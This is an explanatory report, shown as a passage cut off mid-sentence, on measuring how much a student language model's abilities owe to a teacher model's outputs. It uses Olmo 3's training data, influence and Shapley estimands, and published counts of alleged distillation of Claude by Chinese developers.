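# Measuring how much one model's capabilities owe to another model's outputs

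## How one model's outputs end up in another model

Developers train a large language model by having it predict text from an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. People used to write nearly all of that text, but other language models now write a good part of it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can also distil a competitor's model by sending it questions and training their own model on the replies.

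In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they called the practice the "critical core" of those companies' model development. CyberScoop reported that the agencies saw the scale of the effort as a sign of its importance to Chinese industrial policy. In a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Cutting off access would set Chinese developers back a long way if the official is right, but would be only a minor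 setback if the other two are.

### The stages of training

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace a teacher model's text into a student model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) are an exception. With *Olmo 3*, they released the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage of training. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The models are small and a year old, but they were trained in the usual stages.

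Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic PDFs and computer code, learning to predict each token from those before it. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, and *OctoThinker* (2025) lists the use of large-scale synthetic (machine-written) data among its purposes. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contained 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the amount used in pretraining. During mid-training, the 7B model's average score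 rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a set of mathematics benchmarks and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding. About 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens came from sources that the developers label synthetic. Not all of those came from a language model (5 billion are from Flan, a collection that puts existing test questions into templates), and the other 42 billion tokens were selected code, PDFs and web pages, so it would be wrong to attribute the entire gain to other models' outputs.

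The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. The 32B reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained on about 2.25 million of these examples. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which they show the student a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shift its probabilities toward the better one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The student writes its own attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

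How much each stage adds depends heavily on the model. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, the 32B Think model scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after preference tuning and 78.1 after a long run of reinforcement learning. Its sibling Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without writing out long working first, scored 8.2, 23.3 and 57.9 at the same points. These scores are a poor guide to how much each model owes to other models' outputs, because Instruct began its SFT from the copy of Think that had already been through SFT on other models' reasoning. Instruct's large gains after SFT may also depend on that reasoning.

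Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, separated the effects of these training stages in controlled experiments. They trained models of only 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic word problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, and checked whether at least one of 128 attempts got both the steps and the answer right. On problems of the length the model had met in pretraining, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but did not let the model solve new problems. It did let the model solve new, somewhat longer problems, provided the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. They also varied how often pretraining included a second kind of story setting. Reinforcement learning could transfer the skill to that setting, up to the hardest problems in the test,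 when the setting made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it made up 0.1% or none.

There was no teacher in that experiment, and the models were tiny. Still, it suggests how a modest dose of teacher text could matter out of proportion to its size, by giving reinforcement learning a foothold. (The foothold can come from elsewhere, including the student's own better attempts.)

### From probabilities to text

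The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with classifiers, which assign a probability to every possible label. They observed that the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that learns the ratios between these probabilities learns how the teacher model generalises.

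The trouble is that the ratios hide in tiny numbers. A network computes a raw score *z* for each label *i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. With invented scores of 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot, the probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006, and the last two barely affect training. At *T* = 5 the probabilities are 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. The student is trained to match these softened targets at the same high temperature and is then used at *T* = 1.

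On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

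Most distillation today doesn't use the teacher's token probabilities. Developers reach a competitor's model through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive replies, and it returns text. Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, because the interface does not expose the information it needs. It remains possible with a company's own models or with any model whose parameters are public. Through an API, the student sees only the token the teacher chose at each step and nothing about the alternatives. Training on a large volume of text makes up for some of this missing information.

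Generating large amounts of synthetic data takes a lot of computing power, which is part of the appeal of using another developer's model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a US government supercomputer to generate synthetic data. Training the first 32B Think model took 56 days on 1,024 newer chips, or roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours. A developer short of chips can pay to generate data through another developer's API instead.

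### The routes

| Route | Usual stage | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | SFT, sometimes mid-training | The teacher's text |
| Reasoning traces | Mid-training, SFT | The teacher's text, at length |
| Tool-use demonstrations | SFT | The teacher's actions, sometimes with invented results |
| Cleaning and rewriting | Pretraining, mid-training | Other people's content in the teacher's words, or a selection from it |
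| Web pages | Pretraining | The teacher's text, unlabelled |
| Grading | Preference tuning, reinforcement learning | Somebody else's text, plus the teacher's verdict |

In the simplest case, developers train one model on another's plain answers. The Reuters review in AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

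A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, and it shows the student a method as well as a result. Two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the traces in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues also used traces earlier, in mid-training, where they added 840 million tokens of traces in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini demonstrate habits such as checking an answer or working backwards from it. In short trial runs, adding these traces raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics benchmark and 14 to 20 points on two coding benchmarks, compared with a baseline that already included mathematics and code.

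To create training data for tool use, the developer records the teacher model acting as an agent, which calls a search engine or a database, reads the results and decides what to do next. For Olmo 3 Instruct, an agent running on GPT-5 produced 6,600 of these recordings with live web search, and one running on GPT-4.1-mini produced 22,600 with a database of scientific papers. Another 200,000 involved no real tools, and OpenAI models wrote the user's request, the tool's reply and the assistant's actions.

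When a model rewrites existing text, the result draws on both the source and the model. To make one mathematics collection, the Olmo team had Qwen3 rewrite web pages that others had already selected for quality, which produced 5.6 billion tokens for mid-training. The mathematics came from the pages and the presentation from Qwen3. GPT-4o mini similarly turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. When a model only filters text, as GPT-5 did in choosing which search questions to keep, it writes none of the text that remains.

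A developer can train a student on a teacher's outputs without ever querying the teacher. People post chatbot text online, and web crawlers collect it with everything else. One of Olmo 3's crawls ran from September 2024 to June 2025 and almost certainly collected some. Developers can also reuse public datasets that other researchers built by querying a teacher. About 753,000 of Think's SFT examples build on the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3, a collection for which other researchers had already generated traces with QwQ-32B.

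Grading is the hardest route to detect. For some of Think's coding examples, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, and the team kept the solutions that passed. GPT-4.1's tests determined which solutions were kept, though none of its text appears in the examples. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert stresses in Interconnects, the student must learn from its own attempts, so they can't include another model's text. The attempts still have to be graded, and a rule that can check a mathematics answer can't judge the quality of a chat reply. For the general chat prompts, about a fifth of Think's total, Qwen3 32B read each reply and returned a score between 0 and 1. The student receives only that score from the teacher, but over many thousands of replies the scores can still pull it toward the judge's preferences. Searching the student's training text for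 the teacher's phrases would find no trace of this influence.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using its model Claude as a grader in this way. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that those queries were used in a live reinforcement-learning run, because they were spread over so many accounts.

Even when developers train on the teacher's text, they filter it first. The Olmo team deleted SFT examples that mentioned other model developers. They did this to keep the model from introducing itself by a rival's name, but it also removed the easiest clue to where the text came from.

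### Use and contribution

Whether a student model used a teacher's outputs is a separate question from how much they contributed to its capabilities. The scale of querying that impressed the US agencies is direct evidence of use. Contribution is the difference between the student as it is and as it would have been without the teacher. Even heavy use can improve the student only slightly or make it worse.

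Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the strong responses to preference-tune the same starting model, pairing each with a response from a weak 0.6B Qwen model, the average rose to 72.9. A log of requests to Qwen3 32B would have looked the same in both cases. Some of the gain also came from the weak model, because its bad responses gave the preference tuning a useful contrast.

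Substitutes also make it harder to measure how much a student model owes to another model. The rewritten mathematics pages replaced SwallowMath, an existing collection that Meta's Llama models had produced and whose licence was too restrictive for the team. In trial runs, SwallowMath raised scores on two mathematics benchmarks by 16.0 and 24.5 points. The Qwen3 version, with more tokens, raised them by 18.5 and 27.4, so replacing Llama's output did not reduce the gains in mathematics. For code, the team rebuilt a sister collection, and in a first trial their version raised scores by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. Any estimate of how much Llama's rewriting contributes therefore depends on whether the student would otherwise train on Qwen's version, the original web pages, or nothing.

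## Deciding what the estimate should measure

Suppose a developer trains a student model on the outputs of two teachers, A and B, and the student scores 72 on a benchmark. The same base model would have scored 40 with neither teacher's data, 70 with only A's and 68 with only B's. These numbers are made up and assumed to be exact. Several figures could still describe how much the student owes to A. Removing A's data from the mixture lowers the score by 4 points (72 − 68). Adding A's data when there is no other teacher raises it by 30 (70 − 40). The average of the two is 17. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and no further experiment will show which one matters.

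### What has to be fixed first

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list what a question about the influence of training data must contain. One must choose a behaviour *B* to measure, an intervention *P* (the imagined change to the training data) and a training process *T* that turns the changed data into a changed model. The influence of training item *k* on the behaviour, measured on a query *q*, is then

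*I*(*q*, *k*) = E[ *B*(*q*; θₖᶜᶠ) − *B*(*q*; θ_D) ]

θ_D is the actual model, and θₖᶜᶠ is the counterfactual model that *T* would have produced after the intervention. E is an average over training runs, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models. A positive value means the intervention raises the behaviour, so removing useful data gives a negative value.

The definition was written for single training examples, but it works equally well if *k* is everything a teacher contributed. If the behaviour is the benchmark score, the intervention is removal and the process is complete retraining, then A's influence is 68 − 72 = −4. The quantity given by the definition is the estimand, and any method for approximating it is an estimator.

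Li, Zhao and colleagues tested how much these choices matter without approximation. They trained a simple classifier on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The classifier's training problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find almost exactly. They ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, changed one part of the specification, and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

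Agreement fell to 0.41 when the measured behaviour changed from the loss (how improbable the model finds the right label) to the raw score for that label. Agreement between removing a picture and giving it extra weight fell from 0.98 to 0.77 as the extra weight grew. The training process mattered most. Ranking the pictures by the effect of one small training step, and then by the effect of letting the model settle at its new best solution, gave a τ of only 0.04, but five training steps gave nearly the same order as one.

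Approximation error is a separate problem, in which an estimator misses the estimand it is meant to measure. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured it by holding the specification fixed. It grew with the size of the imagined change, because the formulas that need little compute extrapolate from the model as it stands, and removing a whole teacher is a very large change. If two analysts share a specification and disagree, at least one of them has approximated badly, though the disagreement doesn't show which. But analysts with different specifications can report 4 and 30 for teacher A and both be exactly right, so their disagreement is no evidence against either.

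The choice of behaviour also matters in language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, having spoiled the answers to 500 of them and the explanations of another 500. They then tested whether several attribution methods could find the spoiled examples, using a detection score where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.1. For wrong answers, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when they measured influence on the answer letter, but 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured influence on the wording of the explanation. For spoiled explanations, measuring influence on the wording worked better. An investigator who looks only at a student's final answers could therefore miss most of a teacher's effect on its reasoning.

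### What takes the teacher's place

Deleting the teacher's data is the simplest change to imagine, but a student that loses half its training data must then either train for less time or see the rest more often. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, define the "teaching utility" of reasoning traces as the difference between two training runs, only one of which includes the traces. Both runs use the same starting model, questions, verified answers, number of updates and sampling schedule. The run with traces still has more tokens to learn from, and they treat matching the token counts as a separate control. Because both runs share the same questions and answers, the difference would exclude anything a teacher contributed by choosing the questions or supplying the answers.

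A developer who lost access to a teacher model would probably use a substitute, as the Olmo team did when SwallowMath's licence was too restrictive.

Human writing has been a poor substitute for reasoning traces so far. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then tried solutions written by people, but several rounds of refinement failed to bring about the long, exploratory working that reasoning models produce. Compared with those solutions, the teacher's contribution looks almost as large as it does when its traces are deleted and not replaced. A company with a large budget for expert writers might do better than the researchers did, so the result is weaker evidence of what such a company would have lost without the teacher.

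Another open model is often, but not always, a much better substitute. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares students trained on data from three teachers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the students scored 72.2 with AM-Thinking-v1 as the teacher, 62.2 with Qwen3-235B-A22B and 52.8 with DeepSeek-R1. AM-Thinking-v1's contribution is 10 points if Qwen3 would have replaced it and 19.4 if DeepSeek-R1 would have. The next-best teacher also depends on the benchmark, since on MATH500, an easier test, the DeepSeek-R1 student beat the Qwen3 student by 95.8 to 93.9.

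Substitute data can also provide almost no benefit. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter model by the same recipe on data from different teachers. On summary quality, the student of a reasoning teacher beat the untrained base by 18.7 points. The student of a non-reasoning teacher of the same size gained 0.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In this case, the estimate would be nearly the same whether the reasoning teacher's data were deleted or replaced with the other teacher's.

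The student can also supply its own training data, if the developer has it attempt problems and keeps the good attempts. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports markedly better results from training on a model's own traces than on those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. By that comparison, R1's traces made a negative contribution. But some of the models tested were R1-Distill models, which had already learned from R1's outputs, so their own traces were also partly a product of R1.

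The estimate also depends on how carefully the developer filters the model's own attempts. Li, Shi and colleagues had a second model revise and repair Qwen3-8B's drafts, then trained Qwen3-8B on the result. It scored 58.4 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, compared with 42.6 after training on its unedited correct drafts. By this comparison, the editing and selection contributed nearly 16 points. When a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B picked the best drafts instead, with no editing by the second model, training on them gave a score of 55.2, which reduced the gap to 3.2 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a related test that wasn't used in training, the model trained on these better-filtered drafts still trailed the one trained on the revised drafts by 10.9 points.

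Lastly, the student might have received the same data later, either in training or in calendar time. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) doubled the supervised fine-tuning data for a model that had seen no reasoning data in pretraining. The model's average score rose by 7.39%, but it still fell short of the weakest model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. Wang (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, also found that data from the early and late stages of training affects the final model more than data from the middle. If a developer instead obtains A's data six months later but uses it in the same way, the resulting model is the same, so the developer owes A only for the six months that earlier access would have saved.

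### What happens after the change

If a student learns from a teacher and then trains with reinforcement learning, its later training data are its own attempts, which would have been different without the teacher. Rege (2026) shows in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this dependence on the teacher creates two counterfactuals.

Rege gives the example of a learner that chooses an option, sees a reward, updates itself and chooses again. One way to measure what the first reward contributed, which Rege calls replay, is to reduce that reward's weight and keep the second round exactly as it happened. Another is to reduce the weight, then let the altered learner make its second choice afresh and collect new data. The two methods give the same answer when the training data come from a fixed collection, but they can differ when the learner's choices shape the data. Rege constructs a case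 in which the two answers have opposite signs.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises the score of the student trained on both teachers' data from 72 to 80. To measure A's contribution by replay, the developer would train a new student on B's data alone, then train it on the original student's attempts. But A helped train the original student, so the new student would still benefit indirectly from A. If the new student writes its own attempts instead, it starts from 68 and might reach 79 or get stuck at 70, which would make A's contribution to the final score 1 point or 10. Either is plausible, since Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning extended their tiny models' skills only on problems just beyond the models' reach.

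Rege also proves that even complete replay results can't, in general, show what would have happened with fresh data. They can if the learner affects later data only through choices whose probabilities are known, and the real run sometimes made the choices that the altered learner would make. Otherwise, someone has to rerun the later training.

The developer, as well as the student, may respond to the change. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients take extra drugs during a trial. The US FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes a drug's effect regardless of what else patients take from its effect "had no additional medication been available". Either may be worth knowing, but measuring one doesn't measure the other. If the developer can still use B after losing A, the loss is 4 points. If no other teacher is available, it is 30. "Without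 distillation" is ambiguous in the same way as "if the patient does not take additional medication", which the guidance warns could mean that the patient was unable to get it or didn't need it.

### When two teachers teach the same thing

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) describes the simplest way to value a source of training data, which is to remove it and see how far performance falls. The leave-one-out effect of source *i* is *V*(*D*) − *V*(*D* without *i*), where *V* is the score and *D* is the full set of sources. This effect is 4 for A and 2 for B.

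These figures are small because the teachers overlap. Together they raise the score by 32 points, from 40 to 72. Of those points, 4 could come only from A, 2 only from B, and 26 from either. Leave-one-out omits the 26 shared points because the remaining teacher still supplies them.

With complete overlap, the leave-one-out effect is zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of learning in which each skill is worth a fixed amount and any one of several data points is enough to teach it. If at least two points teach each skill, every point has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, even though removing all of them would eliminate every skill. These values correctly measure the effect of removing one point, but they are useless for judging the combined effect of the data.

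The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every order in which the sources could have arrived. It credits each source with the improvement at the moment it joins, and averages over the orders. For *n* sources the formula is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ_S [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n*−1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other sources, and C(*n*−1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. With two teachers there are two orders. A adds 30 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 17. B adds 28 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages to 15.

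| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Effect when added first | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Shapley value | 17 | 15 | 32 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gain of 32, because each teacher's value is its unique points plus half of the shared 26.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the method by fairness. A source that never changes the score should get no credit, two interchangeable sources should get equal credit, and a source's credit on two tests combined should equal the sum of its credit on each. These rules are reasonable for dividing a payment, but the resulting values don't predict the effect of removing a teacher. A's Shapley value is 17, yet the student would lose only 4 points without A.

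*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to the rule that interchangeable sources get equal credit, because it gives a copy as much credit as the original. If B's data were largely a paraphrase of A's, splitting the 26 shared points evenly would credit B for A's work. It would seem fairer to credit A with the 30 points it brings on its own and B with the 2 it adds. Choosing between these splits requires knowing where B's data came from, which can't be determined from the four scores.

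A teacher's Shapley value also depends on which other teachers are included. Suppose we add a third teacher, C, whose data teach only what A's and B's data both teach. The student's score stays at 72, and A's leave-one-out effect stays at 4. But the 26 shared points are now split among three teachers instead of two, so A's Shapley value falls from 17 to about 12.7, and C gets about 8.7 even though adding it didn't raise the score. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) makes the general point that a value computed within one dataset may not make sense in another. An estimate of A's value to one developer therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

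The Banzhaf value is another possible average. It gives every combination of the other sources equal weight, and in the three-teacher case it credits A with 10.5. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that only the Shapley value satisfies its four standard axioms, but that relaxing them allows many alternatives. Which rule to adopt remains an open question.

### Points, thresholds, months and money

So far the behaviour has been a score on one benchmark. A different benchmark can change even the sign of the answer. Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue questions with only the final answers, which raised its MuSiQue score from 34.2 to 56.2 but lowered its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 51.6 to 47.9. Training on its own unedited correct traces gave 42.6 and 52.1. The traces therefore look 13.6 points worse than the answers on one test and 4.2 points better on the other, and the order reversed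 in the same way for all four students they tested. (These runs differed in more than the presence of traces, so they don't measure teaching utility in the strict sense.)

Governments may care more about whether a model can do some dangerous or valuable thing at all. A threshold can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. If the threshold is 71, the student passes only with both teachers, so each was necessary. At 69, it fails without A but passes without B, so a 2-point difference makes A appear to deserve all the credit. At 60, it passes with either teacher alone, so neither was necessary, although it would fall far short if both were removed.

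To express the contribution in months, we estimate how much later the developer would have reached the same score without the other model's outputs. This depends on how fast the developer was improving. At 2 points a month, A's 4 points are equal to two months of progress and its 30 points to fifteen. A steady rate is a generous assumption, since the last few points on a benchmark may be much harder to gain than the first.

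An estimate in money also holds the score fixed, and measures the cost of the cheapest other way to reach it. That cost can be large even when the teacher's effect on the score is zero. A developer who could generate equally good data without the teacher would lose no points by doing so, but would still have to pay for the computing, for which the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours.

Li, Zhao and colleagues prove that influence rankings stay the same if one replaces the measure of behaviour with another that always rises and falls with it. If removing A does more harm than removing B on the first measure, it also does more harm on the second. But the sizes of the two effects, and the ratio between them, can change.

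### Why a percentage share misleads

"A contributed *x* per cent" requires further choices, although it sounds more definite than any of these. A's leave-one-out effect is 6% of the student's score and 13% of the gain from the two teachers. Its Shapley value is 53% of that gain, and its effect when added first is 94%.

Assigning each cause a share of an effect makes sense when the causes are additive. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force from its own law, and the forces add, so it is reasonable to ask which contributed more to the acceleration.

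The gain from teacher data depends on the base model, so the shares of a student's performance credited to each can sum to more than 100%. Suppose training on teacher A's data raises a strong base model's score from 40 to 70 but a weak one's only from 10 to 12, because the weak model can't follow the reasoning. The strong student scores 60 points above the weak base. It would lose 30 of those points (50%) without A's data, and 58 (97%) if it had started from the weak base instead. The two shares sum to 147% because 28 of the points require both the data and the strong base, and so are counted twice.

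The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this difficulty for genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). He observed that we can measure two bricklayers' contributions by counting each man's bricks, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He also warned against using a share to predict the effect of an intervention. A trait that is entirely heritable in a population today can still change completely with the environment. Similarly, A's share of the student's gain is 53%, but blocking A would reduce that gain by only an eighth.

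The effect of training data can depend heavily on the base model. When Li, Shi and colleagues trained different students on MuSiQue's final answers, Qwen3-4B's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose by 21.5 points and Gemma4-E4B's fell by 19.4. Those answers didn't come from a teacher model, but the result shows that one can say little about the value of data without naming the student. A stronger starting point doesn't always help either, since Gemma4-E4B was far ahead before training.

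Statisticians can assign causes shares that add up to 100% if they adopt a rule for dividing the part that the causes produce jointly. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lung cancer in asbestos workers who smoke. The risk is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever protects anybody and nothing confounds the comparison, smoking was necessary for about 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures, and asbestos for about 79%. These shares, based on the "but-for" test used in law, total 164%.

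Luo and colleagues then split responsibility evenly wherever both exposures play an active part, which gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for neither. This amounts to averaging the effect of adding smoking first and the effect of adding it second, as the Shapley value does for teacher A. They chose the even split as a convention, for its symmetry. Better data on cancer rates would make the percentages more precise, but couldn't show that half is the right fraction.

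### Stating the estimand

The FDA guidance tells researchers to define the estimand first and choose the method afterwards, so that the data and tools to hand don't end up deciding the question. It also accepts that some estimands can't be estimated reliably, in which case researchers may need to choose another. Drury (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, lists the five components of an estimand in a clinical trial as population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and intercurrent events (things that happen after treatment begins and affect what the results mean). For distillation, they translate into a short checklist:

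1. Name the student, including its base model and the date or saved copy in question.
2. Define the teacher's contribution (text, grades, choice of questions) and exactly what replaces it.
3. Choose the outcome: which benchmark, what threshold, or the time or money needed to reach a fixed level.
4. State what happens next, including whether later training starts afresh and which other teachers the developer may use.
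5. Specify the summary, such as an average difference over repeated runs or a Shapley value, and for a share, state what it is a share of.

For teacher A, a complete statement might read: "the average difference in benchmark score, over five training runs, between this base model fine-tuned on A's and B's data and the same model fine-tuned on B's data alone. Both versions get the same number of updates, nothing replaces A's data, and neither version is trained further." Measured this way, the difference is 4.

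## Counting and dating the outputs a student was trained on

Retraining a student without teacher A's data requires knowing which data came from A. The made-up example assumed this was known, but few developers publish this information. Investigators therefore have to establish the student's exposure, meaning which of the teacher's outputs it was trained on and when. Their sources are the provider's logs, the developer's records and whatever either company has made public.

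### Where the evidence comes from

A provider's logs record each account's prompts and the model's replies, but the name on the account is often false. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic explains how it linked accounts to three Chinese developers. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and sometimes checked its findings with other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used their metadata to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the requests also matched the company's published product plans.

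Logs can miss much of a student's exposure to other models' outputs. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that developers also buy transcripts from resellers. Some of those resellers run proxy services that save their customers' conversations without telling them, and these conversations appear in the provider's logs only as another customer's traffic. One provider's logs also exclude queries to competitors' models, such as the 100,000 in a separate attack on Gemini that Google has reported, according to Lawfare.

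Logs can overcount too. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator could easily attribute one company's queries to another. Developers also use Claude for work other than generating training data. Alibaba's staff used it to help build reinforcement-learning environments and to research model architecture, which may well have improved Alibaba's models but isn't distillation.

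The developer's own training records are much better evidence because they can show which outputs went into which training run. The Olmo team published theirs, but DeepSeek has published far less. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an item-by-item assessment by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives the company credit for describing the sources and purpose of synthetic data, but none for disclosing how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses or what its web crawler is called.

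Even full records may not reach back far enough. Lambert gives an example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*: a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text, runs the small model over a large collection of PDFs, and trains a new model on the result. The new model's records would list PDFs. Whether it counts as distilled from GPT depends on how many steps back one traces the data.

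Research papers often name the teacher model and give the number of examples. AsiaOne describes two papers that Reuters reviewed. In the first, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers trained smaller Qwen models on non-Chinese material generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the second, from February 2026, researchers from the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating programming agents. But a paper covers only one project, and the data from that project may never have been used to train the company's main models. Companies also have little reason to publish work that breaks a provider's terms of service.

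### Anthropic's counts

The most detailed public figures are Anthropic's. In February 2026 it reported that three companies had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to the US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, says the campaign described in the letter ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. In September Anthropic published a report with a larger count for Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives that report's figures for four other companies.

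| Company | Disclosed (2026) | Period observed | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | 13 million | |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
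| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are one provider's counts of traffic to its own models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, describes the February and June figures as lower bounds over differing periods. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers a shorter period, so its daily rate is more than three times as high. The two Alibaba counts overlap for five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The jump in DeepSeek's figure between February and September could reflect better detection as well as heavier use.

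The counts are also of exchanges (roughly, one request and its reply) rather than training examples. An agent fixing a software bug may make dozens of requests, which a developer could save as a single example. One exchange can also yield more than one example, as in the Shanghai Jiao Tong project that translated o1's answers and got about two examples from each.

### From exchanges to tokens

To compare these figures with a training set, Lambert converts exchanges into tokens in Interconnects. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million of the February exchanges, so

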